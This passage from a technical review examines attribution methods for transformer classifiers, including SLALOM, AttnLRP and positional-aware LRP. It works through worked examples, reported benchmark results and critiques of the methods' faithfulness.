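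This argument is weak because it would apply only if the block had to memorise a separate answer for each text. An additive rule needs only one number per token. Ordinary fully connected networks learned such a rule in Leemann and colleagues' own experiments, even though the number of possible texts was just as large.

A transformer with a classification token could also compute the sum quite simply. Take three words with weights of 1.5, 0.6 and −1.0, which add up to 1.1. If the head attends equally to the words and the classification token, the average weight over the four tokens is 0.275 and the classification token's share of attention is 0.25. The feed-forward block only has to divide the first number by the second to get 1.1, and the same division works for every text.

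The division does have a drawback. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied the closely related task of counting how often a token occurs. They note that averaging makes counting impossible without positional encodings, because writing a text twice leaves all the averages unchanged. Marking the last position removes this obstacle. In one of their constructions, the feed-forward block has to invert a fraction to recover the count, and they proved that the block's width must then grow in proportion to the length of the text. This is much slower than exponential growth, but it still limits a model of fixed size.

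Learning the rule is a separate difficulty. When Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers to count in texts of 50 tokens, the error rose sharply as soon as the test texts exceeded that length.

*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) gives the additivity argument some support for long texts. In an additive model, an extra word has its full effect however long the text is. The paper proves that in a transformer, if position information fades with distance, repeating the last token changes the final activation less and less as the text grows. In the language model Gemma 7B, sequences of about 50 ones were already almost indistinguishable from sequences with an additional one.

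For BERT and GPT-2, the models in Leemann and colleagues' main experiments, non-additivity is therefore an observation and not a theorem.

### The SLALOM formula

SLALOM gives each token $t$ a value $v(t)$ and an importance $s(t)$, and combines them with a softmax:

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(s(t_j))}$$

SLALOM is a very small attention layer with one head and no positional encoding. Its attention weights don't depend on a query, so a token gets the same weight from every other token. Leemann and colleagues proved that a transformer can represent any SLALOM exactly. The embedding of each token stores its $s$ and $v$, the head uses $s$ as the attention score and $v$ as the value, and the remaining blocks pass the result on.

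For example, "the" might have a value of 1 and an importance of −2, "good" a value of 2 and an importance of 1, and "awful" a value of −3 and an importance of 2.

| Text | Total weight of "good" | Contribution of "good" | SLALOM output | Sum of the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| good good | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 |
| the good | 0.95 | 1.91 | 1.95 | 3 |
| good awful | 0.27 | 0.54 | −1.66 | −1 |
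| good good awful | 0.42 | 0.85 | −0.88 | 1 |

The word "good" contributes 1.91 next to "the" but only 0.54 next to "awful", although its two scores are the same in both cases. Repeating "good" has no effect when it is the only word, but it does when there is another word, because the repetition gives "good" a larger share of the total weight.

SLALOM can also represent some redundancy that a linear surrogate cannot, as in the earlier example of a model that needs only one of two passages with the same fact. If each passage has a value of 1 and an importance of 0, and the rest of the prompt has a value of 0 and an importance of −4, the output is 0 with neither passage, 0.98 with one and 0.99 with both.

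### Recovering the scores

If the target model really is a SLALOM, a short series of queries reveals all its scores. The value of a word is the output for that word alone. The output for a pair then gives the difference between the two importances:

$$\alpha = \frac{F(t, u) - v(u)}{v(t) - v(u)}, \qquad s(t) - s(u) = \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

In the example, querying the model on each word alone gives values of 1 for "the", 2 for "good" and −3 for "awful". The output for "good awful" is −1.66, so the weight of "good" is (−1.66 + 3)/(2 + 3) ≈ 0.27, and its importance is 1 lower than that of "awful". The same calculation on the output for "the good" gives "the" an importance 3 lower than that of "good". The values take three queries and the importances take two. For a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the total is $2|V| - 1$ queries.

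Only differences between importances matter, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the softmax unchanged. Leemann and colleagues therefore fix the sum of the importances, for instance at 0. The method also needs pairs of words with different values, since a pair with equal values gives the same output whatever the weights are. Every word can be paired with a word with a different value unless the model's output is constant.

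*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains why this property matters. If the available queries cannot distinguish between the candidate explanations, several incompatible ones can fit equally well. Only one SLALOM explanation fits, provided that the target model is itself a SLALOM.

Leemann and colleagues checked this by training transformers on artificial data that followed a SLALOM with known scores, then fitting a new SLALOM to the trained transformers. The mean squared error was below 0.02 for the scores and below 0.0002 for the log odds, so the transformers had learned the rule and the fit had recovered it.

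### Fitting SLALOM to a real model

Estimates from the minimal set of queries are unstable in practice. If two words have values that differ by only 0.1, an error of 0.05 in the output for the pair shifts the estimated weight by 0.5. Leemann and colleagues therefore use many more queries and propose two fitting procedures.

SLALOM-eff is the faster one. It draws pairs of words at random from the text, runs the target model on each pair, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent to reduce the squared error. Each run takes little computation because the inputs are short. With 1,000 samples on BLOOM, a language model with 7.1 billion weights, an explanation took 0.6 seconds, compared with 16 for LIME and 25 for SHAP. However, the target model never processes the full text, so word pairs may not show when "bad" has an unusual role in a particular sentence.

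SLALOM-fidel stays close to the original text by removing at most five tokens at random. It records the outputs and fits the scores in two alternating steps. The first step holds the importances fixed, which makes SLALOM linear in the values, so ordinary least squares finds the best ones. The second step holds the values fixed and improves the importances.

Unlike AT2, both procedures must be rerun for each text, but SLALOM needs only the target model's outputs. Leemann and colleagues applied it to GPT-4 models, whose weights and attention are not public, using the probabilities that OpenAI's API returns.

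### From two scores to one

Most tests of token scores require a single number per token, so Leemann and colleagues use $v(t_i)\exp(s(t_i))$, which ranks tokens by their contributions $\alpha_i v(t_i)$ to the output.

They present this number as the rate at which the output changes when a token fades out, but their own derivation leads to a different formula. They attach a presence $\lambda_i$ to each token, equal to 1 when the token is there and 0 when it is gone. The derivative with all tokens present is

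$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \lambda_i} = \alpha_i\,\bigl(v(t_i) - F\bigr)$$

The derivative depends on the difference between the token's value and the current output, so it isn't proportional to $v(t_i)\exp(s(t_i))$ and can even have the opposite sign. In "the good", the contribution of "the" is +0.05. But its value of 1 is below the output of 1.95, so its derivative is −0.05, and deleting it raises the output to 2. The derivative is therefore better for predicting the effect of a deletion. It would be easy to test whether this also holds on real models.

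### Tests on additive data

Leemann and colleagues made an artificial dataset from ten words to find out whether trained transformers can learn an additive rule. Each word has a weight, and the sum of the weights in a text gives the log odds of a positive label. For example, "perfect" has a weight of 1.5, "good" 0.6, "worst" −1.5 and "movie" 0. The texts vary in length and average 15 words. They trained versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 with 1 to 12 layers on this data.

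They then tested the models on repetitions of "perfect". The fully connected networks followed the expected straight line fairly well, while the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant. A four-layer BERT gave these log odds:

| Text | True log odds | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| worst | −1.5 | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 | 0.0 |

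No additive model fits BERT's outputs, even with separate weights for each position. To fit the first two rows, an additive model must give "perfect" no effect in second position, but adding "perfect" after "worst" raises the output by 2.6. A SLALOM with values of 2.5 and −2.6 and equal importances predicts −0.05 for the last row and is off by at most 0.1 on the other rows.

However, these test texts are very unlike the training data. With the lengths Leemann and colleagues used, a text of one or two words would appear about once in two million samples. So the experiment shows which rule the transformers extend to unfamiliar texts, but not how they behave on ordinary ones.

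For ordinary texts, Leemann and colleagues fitted several surrogate models to the transformers' outputs on 10,000 new samples. The table shows each surrogate's mean squared error.

| Target model | Linear surrogate | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 1 layer | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| DistilBERT, 1 layer | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| DistilBERT, 12 layers | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-2, 1 layer | 0.20 | 0.17 |
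| GPT-2, 12 layers | 0.26 | 0.20 |

SLALOM always fits better than a linear surrogate, but for GPT-2 the gap is small. The true log odds in this dataset have a variance of about 5.6, so if the transformers' outputs vary about as much, a linear surrogate misses only 4% to 9% of the variation. The linear errors are probably this small because most texts have between 10 and 20 words, and when lengths are so similar, an average is nearly proportional to a sum.

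In a related test, Leemann and colleagues computed SHAP values for repetitions of "perfect". Under the rule used to generate the data, each value should be 1.5, but for BERT and GPT-2 the values were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. The SHAP values were still faithful to the models, which hadn't learned the rule. If a model's output stays at 2.5 however often the word occurs, each copy's share has to shrink as the number of copies grows.

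### Tests on film and restaurant reviews

Leemann and colleagues also tested SLALOM on real reviews from IMDB and Yelp. In the test that best measures faithfulness, they removed up to ten random tokens from a text and used the scores to predict how much the output would change. The test covers the size of the predicted effects as well as their order. SLALOM-fidel's mean squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, a form of relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the layers.

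Part of SLALOM-fidel's advantage may come from its samples. It learns from texts with up to five tokens missing, which closely resemble the test texts, while LIME and SHAP normally learn from texts with many more words missing. The comparison didn't include a linear surrogate fitted to the same samples as SLALOM-fidel, which would show how much of the improvement is due to the softmax.

Leemann and colleagues then ran two ranking tests. In the insertion test, they added tokens in order of their scores, and a lower result means the original prediction returned sooner. In the deletion test, a higher result means the prediction fell sooner. The table gives averages over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, with 5,000 samples per text for SLALOM, SHAP and LIME.

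| Method | IMDB insertion | IMDB deletion | Yelp insertion | Yelp deletion | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLALOM-fidel | 0.032 | 0.866 | 0.021 | 0.687 | 3.8 |
| SLALOM-eff | 0.049 | 0.852 | 0.029 | 0.801 | 2.0 |
| SHAP | 0.032 | 0.868 | 0.018 | 0.854 | 11.6 |
| LIME | 0.094 | 0.731 | 0.053 | 0.663 | 3.9 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.041 | 0.850 | 0.022 | 0.788 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.502 | 0.172 | 0.242 | 0.247 | 0.02 |

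The 0.032 on IMDB comes from the insertion test, as the paper's text and appendix show, although the caption calls it a deletion result. SLALOM-fidel equals SHAP on that test and nearly equals it on IMDB deletion, in a third of the time. It does much worse than SHAP on Yelp deletion, possibly because a model fitted to texts with at most five missing tokens no longer works well when most of the text is gone.

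LIME's poor averages come mostly from GPT-2. On IMDB insertion, for instance, it scored 0.230 for GPT-2 but 0.024 and 0.027 for the other two models, about as good as SLALOM.

Good rankings are also weak evidence that the softmax form is right. Leemann and colleagues repeated the tests on a plain feed-forward network that takes weighted word frequencies as input and has no attention. SLALOM-eff beat LIME and SHAP there too, scoring 0.960 on deletion against 0.948 for LIME and 0.802 for SHAP.

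The SLALOM paper tests how well scores agree with human judgment using Yelp reviews in which annotators had marked the words that justified the rating. Agreement is measured as the probability that a randomly chosen marked word scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so random scores would give 0.5.

| Target model | Value | Importance | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.786 | 0.807 | 0.801 |
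| DistilBERT | 0.688 | 0.681 | 0.686 |
| GPT-2 | 0.674 | 0.685 | 0.683 |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion weights | 0.739 | 0.712 | 0.740 |
| Mamba, 2.8 billion weights | 0.615 | 0.437 | 0.535 |

Leemann and colleagues conclude that, among the SLALOM scores, importance predicts human judgements best for the three smaller models, but its lead over value is only 0.008 on average. Relevance propagation did slightly better than every SLALOM score on all three models, with 0.813, 0.703 and 0.699.

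Mamba isn't a transformer; it processes text in sequence and has no softmax attention. SLALOM's importance scores for Mamba agree with the annotators less often than guessing would, so they seem to have little meaning. Leemann and colleagues recommend SLALOM only for models known to have attention-like behaviour.

Leemann and colleagues also computed how much more often each word occurs in positive than in negative reviews. The rank correlation with this measure was 0.64 for value and 0.34 for importance, averaged over the three smaller models. Value therefore mostly reflects a word's sentiment. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but a very low importance, so almost any other word could outweigh it.

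Having both scores can help find weaknesses in a classifier. Leemann and colleagues looked for words with high importance and strongly negative values in a BERT model trained on film reviews. Besides obviously critical words, they found "somehow", "probably", "maybe" and "surprised". With four small edits, such as adding some of these words, they changed the model's classification of a positive review to negative without really changing the review's meaning. Because the edits directly changed the model's input, the result confirms that the scores had identified words with real influence, although this is only one review.

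### What SLALOM cannot represent

The output of a SLALOM is a weighted average of values, so it always lies between the lowest and highest value in the text. A SLALOM therefore can't reproduce some effects of negation. In the invented classifier from the beginning, the probability of "positive" is 0.40 for "not", 0.10 for "bad" and 0.70 for "not bad", so the phrase is more positive than either of its words. The SLALOM with the smallest squared error in log odds gives both "not" and "not bad" a probability of about 0.555. Intensifiers are a problem too, because a SLALOM can't rate "very good" as more positive than "good" unless "very" has a higher value than "good".

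SLALOM also ignores word order. Any single SLALOM gives "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same output because they contain the same words. Fitting a new SLALOM to each text can give the words different scores in each, but every occurrence of a word within a text still has the same value and importance. This is true of both occurrences of "bad" in "not bad at first, but bad by the end".

The effect of repetition can also depend on position, which a SLALOM cannot represent. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) reports that repeated text has different effects at two positions on a language model's ability to retrieve information, even when the preceding text is matched.

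Context therefore enters SLALOM only through the sum in the softmax, to which every other token contributes in the same way. The attention layer that Christensen and Smith added to their importance function can use a rule such as "look at the next token", because it has attention queries and relative position encodings. Adding these to SLALOM would let "not" act on the word after it, but the scores would be harder to interpret, and five queries to the model would no longer be enough to recover them for three words. No one seems to have published such an extension.

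## Relevance propagation through positional encodings

SLALOM gives a word the same two scores wherever it appears in a text. In June 2025, Bakish and colleagues published Positional-Aware LRP (PA-LRP), a method that scores each token's position as well as its content. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that did well in the tests of SLALOM and PR-XAI.

### Passing the output back layer by layer

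LRP starts from one output of the target model, such as the logit for "positive", and passes it backwards through the network. Each neuron divides the amount it receives among its inputs, in proportion to what each input contributed. This amount is the neuron's relevance. For a linear layer that computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}$, the relevance of input $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

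where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The total should stay the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

Suppose a network has inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$. It computes $h_1 = 2x_1 + x_2 = 4$ and $h_2 = 3x_1 - x_2 = 1$, and its output is $h_1 + 2h_2 = 6$. The backward pass gives $h_1$ a score of 4 and $h_2$ a score of 2. The two inputs contributed equally to $h_1$, so each gets 2 from it. They contributed 3 and −2 to $h_2$, whose score is twice its value, so they get 6 and −4 from it. The final scores are 8 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$, which add up to 6. Because this network is linear, the scores also equal the effect of deleting each input.

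In a nonlinear network, conservation doesn't make the scores faithful. Dividing the output equally among all the tokens would conserve it too.

The original rules came from image recognition, and *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) points out that they don't apply directly to attention layers. Normalisation layers are also a problem because they divide a vector by its standard deviation, so doubling the vector leaves the result almost unchanged. Multiplying gradients by inputs therefore gives relevances that nearly cancel out, which *XAI for Transformers* (2022) calls a relevance collapse. That paper treats the standard deviation as a constant to fix this, which makes the layer linear. Its method, CP-LRP, also treats the attention weights as constants, so relevance reaches the tokens only through the value vectors.

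### How AttnLRP handles attention

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, wanted relevance to reach the queries and keys as well, so they needed rules for the softmax and for the product of attention weights and values.

In a product, neither factor contributes anything without the other. If a rule treats each factor in turn as the constant, both receive the full relevance and the total doubles. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* corrects this by rescaling afterwards. AttnLRP gives each factor half, which is also the Shapley value when zero stands for a missing factor. For a head's output $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip}$, the attention weight $A_{ji}$ receives

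$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\,R(O_{jp})$$

and the value $V_{ip}$ receives the same expression summed over $j$ instead of $p$.

For the softmax, AttnLRP approximates the function by its tangent at the actual input. An attention score $x_i$ with softmax weight $s_i$ receives

$$R(x_i) = x_i\Bigl(R(s_i) - s_i\sum_j R(s_j)\Bigr)$$

If a head has attention scores of 2 and 1, its attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the values are the scalars 2 and −1, the two products of weight and value are 1.46 and −0.27, and the output is 1.19. Half of each product goes to the attention weight as relevance, so the weights receive 0.73 and −0.13. The softmax rule turns these into 0.59 and −0.29 for the attention scores, which reduces the total relevance from about 0.60 to about 0.30.

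Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing relevance to a bias term. They argue that the softmax contains a constant, because it gives each of $N$ tokens a weight of $1/N$ even when all its inputs are zero. Assigning all the relevance to the inputs instead can give relevance to an input of zero, and the next step then divides by a number close to zero. In one of their examples, this produced scores as large as $10^{15}$, compared with at most 4 for AttnLRP.

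The scores were tested on LLaMA 2 7B by removing input tokens, first in order from most to least relevant and then in the reverse order, and measuring the area between the two curves. A larger area indicates better scores.

| Method | Film reviews (IMDB) | Next word (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Rollout with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
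| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP needs about as much computation as one backward pass. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) showed that ordinary gradient software can compute the same scores after small changes to a few layers. This version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original code.

Arras and colleagues also tested whether the methods could find the subject that determines whether a verb is singular or plural. On Llama 3.2 1B, AttnLRP ranked the subject among the top two tokens in 88% of cases, compared with 69% for the version of LRP with constant attention weights. On GPT-2 Small, AttnLRP did worse than that version, at 71% compared with 74%, and they could not explain why. Researchers still use AttnLRP, for example to analyse language models' mistakes in *Contrastive Attribution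 in the Wild* (2026) and to reduce false statements about images in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026).

### Where positional relevance goes missing

In a model with absolute encodings, the first layer receives the sum $z_i = E_i + P_i$ of a token's embedding and its position vector, so the relevance of $z_i$ belongs partly to the embedding and partly to the position. Bakish and colleagues point out that a method which reports only the embedding's share breaks conservation, because it discards the position's share. They measured this loss in three sizes of DeiT, an image classifier that divides each picture into patches. Position accounted for 16.75% of the relevance in the smallest model, 22.39% in the middle one and 9.22% in the largest.

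A method could avoid the loss by stopping the propagation at $z_i$. Its scores would then sum to the total relevance, but each would combine the relevance of the word with that of its position.

Rotary encodings raise a different problem because earlier rules treat the rotation as a constant, so all the relevance of a rotated query passes to the query itself. This step conserves relevance but attributes any effect of the tokens' positions to the tokens themselves.

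Bakish and colleagues give the example of a tiny attention layer that uses ALiBi, a relative encoding that adds a bias proportional to distance to each attention score. The query, key and value weights are all zero, and the values are a constant, so the output depends only on position. Earlier propagation rules give both tokens a relevance of zero. Bakish and colleagues call this explanation unfaithful, which is right only if the scores should also cover position. As scores for the words alone, the zeros are correct, because changing either word would leave the output the same.

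### Position-token pairs

PA-LRP therefore changes what counts as an input. Instead of the embedding $E_i$ alone, the input at position $i$ is

$$\bigl(E_i,\ (P_{i,1}, P_{i,2}, \dots, P_{i,K})\bigr)$$

with a separate positional part for each of the $K$ layers. Models with absolute encodings need only one such part, because they add position only once. Models with rotary encodings apply the rotation again in every layer, so each layer's positional part collects the relevance that reaches the rotation there.

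**Learned encodings.** Adding two vectors is a linear operation with weights of 1, so the rule for linear layers applies directly to each entry:

$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\,R(z_i)$$

Suppose an entry of the position vector is 1 and the matching entry of the word embedding is 3. If their sum has a relevance of 8, the position gets 2 and the word gets 6.

**Sine and cosine encodings.** The same formula works with the fixed sine and cosine values in place of the learned vector. Relevance does not have to pass through the sine and cosine functions.

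**Rotary encodings.** The model multiplies the query $q_i$ and the key $k_i$ by a rotation matrix $M_i$, giving $\tilde q_i = M_i q_i$ and $\tilde k_i = M_i k_i$. These are matrix products, so AttnLRP's rule gives half of the relevance to each factor. The rotation's total is

$$R(M_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}R(\tilde q_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}R(\tilde k_i)$$

and the other half continues through the query and key to the token.

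For example, rotating the query (2, 1) by 30 degrees gives (1.23, 1.87). If these two numbers have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4, the four entries of the rotation matrix receive 0.42, −0.12, 0.11 and 0.09. They add up to 0.5, half of the total relevance.

For ALiBi, the rule for addition first divides the relevance of an attention score between the query-key product and the distance bias. The bias is proportional to $i - j$, so the same rule then divides its share between positions $i$ and $j$. The published formula gives both positions positive shares, but the rule requires a minus sign for $j$. Without it, the two shares don't add up to the bias's share.

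Bakish and colleagues prove that their rules for positional encodings inside attention conserve relevance, but they assume that the underlying LRP method also conserves it. AttnLRP does not fully conserve relevance, because the softmax absorbs part of it.

### Combining the two into one score

The final score of a token adds up the relevance of its embedding and of its positional parts in all layers, but counts only the positive entries:

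$$R_i = \sum_d R(E_i)_d^+ + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{d} R(P_{i,k})_d^+$$

The superscript $+$ means that negative numbers are set to zero, which raises the positional relevance in the rotation example from 0.5 to 0.62. The final scores therefore no longer add up to the model's output, although conservation was a main reason for introducing the new rules. The scores also can't show that a word counts against a prediction.

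With absolute encodings, the filter can inflate scores much more. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* notes that relevance can become very large when two added numbers nearly cancel. If a position entry is 1 and the embedding entry is −0.9, their sum is 0.1. A relevance of 0.2 then splits into 2 for the position and −1.8 for the word. The filter removes the −1.8 and leaves 2, which is ten times the original relevance.

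### Results on text

Bakish and colleagues tested PA-LRP on three language models trained to classify IMDB reviews: LLaMA 2 7B, a version of it with less precise weights, and the much smaller TinyLlama. They also tested LLaMA 3 8B, without further training, on multiple-choice questions and on predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles. They compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP, the baseline, and with a version that used only the positional relevance.

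The generation test is an insertion test like the one for SLALOM, and the pruning test removes the least relevant tokens first. Both tests measure the area under the curve of the model's output (higher is better) and the error relative to the output for the full text (lower is better). The table shows the generation test results, with the area before the slash and the error after it.

| Target model and task | AttnLRP | Position only | PA-LRP |
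|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, reviews | 0.779 / 7.63 | 0.771 / 6.79 | 0.796 / 6.52 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, less precise weights | 0.774 / 11.35 | 0.758 / 10.73 | 0.785 / 10.14 |
| TinyLlama, reviews | 0.803 / 8.07 | 0.788 / 3.92 | 0.806 / 4.92 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, multiple choice | 0.365 / 66.4 | 0.374 / 61.0 | 0.377 / 61.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, next word | 0.559 / 41.7 | 0.557 / 40.5 | 0.562 / 40.5 |

Across both tests, PA-LRP beat AttnLRP in 19 of 20 comparisons. The exception was the pruning error on TinyLlama, which was 4.08 for PA-LRP and 4.03 for AttnLRP. Many of the gains are small, and the tables don't report uncertainty. The paper also reports a 51.41% improvement for TinyLlama, but that figure is for the position-only version. PA-LRP reduced the same error by 39%.

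How the relevance is added up matters as much as the new rules. When Bakish and colleagues removed the separate positional parts for each layer, the area on LLaMA 2 7B fell from 0.796 to 0.759 in the generation test and from 0.790 to 0.758 in the pruning test. Both results are below AttnLRP's. Bakish and colleagues don't say whether they also removed negative relevance from the AttnLRP scores, so removing it may account for part of PA-LRP's advantage.

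PA-LRP leaves the target model's weights and outputs unchanged. Bakish and colleagues say it needs computing resources comparable to those of a single backward pass, but they report no running times or memory use.

### Results on images

The image experiments used DeiT on ImageNet. With the least relevant patches removed first, PA-LRP preserved the original prediction better than AttnLRP in all three model sizes, by an average of 3.97 points. Removing the most relevant patches first gave mixed results. PA-LRP did worse in three of six comparisons, by at most 1.2 points. These differences are small in absolute terms, but on the smallest model PA-LRP's score for the predicted class was 28% worse than AttnLRP's (3.58 against 2.80, where lower is better).

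Positional relevance also raised the overlap between the maps and outlines of the objects in the pictures, from 50.1% to 51.4% for the largest model and from 52.9% to 55.9% for the smallest. In the example pictures, positional relevance covered whole animals, while AttnLRP picked out scattered patches. A map that covers the whole object may be easier to understand, but it isn't necessarily more faithful, because a classifier might recognise a bird from its beak alone.

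### When a positional score reflects the rule

The position-only version did about as well as AttnLRP on text, which Bakish and colleagues take as evidence that positional relevance carries an important signal. For rotary encodings, a simpler explanation is that the rotation always receives half of the relevance of the rotated query and key, whatever its angle. At position 0 the angle is zero, so the rotation leaves the query unchanged but still receives half of the relevance. A token's position-only score therefore largely measures how relevant its queries and keys are. Those depend on the words, so the score can rank tokens well even if their order hardly matters.

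A simple control would be to insert a matrix that does nothing, apply the same rule to it and see whether its scores do equally well in the tests.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the half-and-half rule has a related weakness, because its scores depend on how a product is grouped. The product 2 × 3 × 4 is 24 with either grouping. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the rule gives 2, 3 and 4 scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The paper also compares two image classifiers that have identical weights and outputs but group their matrix multiplications differently. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

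The rule for learned encodings has a similar ambiguity. Adding 1 to an entry of every position vector and subtracting 1 from the same entry of every embedding changes none of the sums, so the model behaves the same. In the earlier example, however, the position entry rises from 1 to 2 and the embedding entry falls from 3 to 2, which raises position's share of the relevance from 2 to 4. The percentages for DeiT therefore depend partly on how training happened to divide each sum between position and embedding.

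ALiBi's bias is the same between positions 5 and 3 as between positions 105 and 103. If that bias has a relevance of 1, the rule gives the later position 2.5 in the first pair and 52.5 in the second. Even if the earlier position had the correct minus sign, the filter for negative numbers would remove the negative relevance that should balance these values.

Positional scores also depend on the underlying method. CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants, so no relevance would reach a rotary encoding and every positional score would be zero. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either CP-LRP or AttnLRP. On BERT, You and colleagues compared each method's scores with the effect of deleting each token separately. The correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP on short film reviews (SST), and 0.26 and 0.25 on the longer IMDB reviews. Most of CP-LRP's improvement came from bypassing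 the softmax in the middle and later layers. In a test that removed tokens cumulatively, AttnLRP was slightly better on the short reviews and CP-LRP on the long ones.

Deletion tests can't show how much relevance is due to position, because removing a token removes both its word and its position. A direct test would keep the words and change only the positions, for instance by increasing the distance between two tokens in the rotary encoding. If the positional scores are faithful, moving the tokens with the highest scores should change the output most.

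### Positional preferences in other attribution methods

A score can also favour certain positions without any explicit positional rule. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, measured this bias in six methods, none of them a form of LRP: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, versions of both multiplied by the input, LIME and a form of SHAP. They compared BERT, which has learned absolute encodings, with ModernBERT, which has rotary ones.

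Their first experiment used texts of 20 tokens in random order, with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and the third arranged different punctuation marks. For each dataset they trained both models with ten random starting values and recorded which token each method ranked highest in 1,000 test texts. Without bias, every position and every type of token should rank highest equally often. They measured how far the results differed from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. The table gives averages over the six methods.

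| Dataset | Position: BERT | Position: ModernBERT | Token type: BERT | Token type: ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

ModernBERT tended to have less positional bias and more bias towards certain tokens. Rotary encodings may be one reason, but the models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding.

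The explanation method also affects the measured positional bias. For ModernBERT on full stops and commas, the bias was 0.66 with plain gradients, which strongly favoured the first token, and 0.07 with LIME. Both methods were applied to the same trained models, so at least one of them gave distorted results.

Kamp and colleagues found that the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest positional bias in all six combinations of model and dataset. They suggest treating outliers with caution. But the two measures aren't independent. If most methods are close to an even distribution, the method furthest from the others will usually also be the furthest from it.

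Kamp and colleagues ran two standard faithfulness tests, one that removes the top token and one that removes everything else. Neither test revealed the bias of plain gradients, because the models had learned nothing and removing tokens hardly changed their outputs.

The second experiment used real sentences and a learnable task, recognising statements about cause and effect. Each text contained three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and appeared in all six possible orders. If the same sentence is decisive whatever the order, the top-ranked sentence should appear equally often in first, second and third position. Both models had F1 scores above 0.98. For BERT, the methods were slightly biased towards the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. Bias was lower overall for ModernBERT, but for causal texts it was 0.11 with SHAP and only 0.01 with LIME.

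Kamp and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to the methods, because the design balances words and positions. That explains the disagreement between SHAP and LIME on ModernBERT better than it explains the results on BERT, where several methods were biased in the same direction. BERT itself may rely more on the last sentence when all three contain equally good evidence, and a faithful method would then have to show this. Deleting each sentence in turn, in every order, would reveal whether BERT has this preference. The same texts would also suit PA-LRP, since only the positions of the words change across the six orders.
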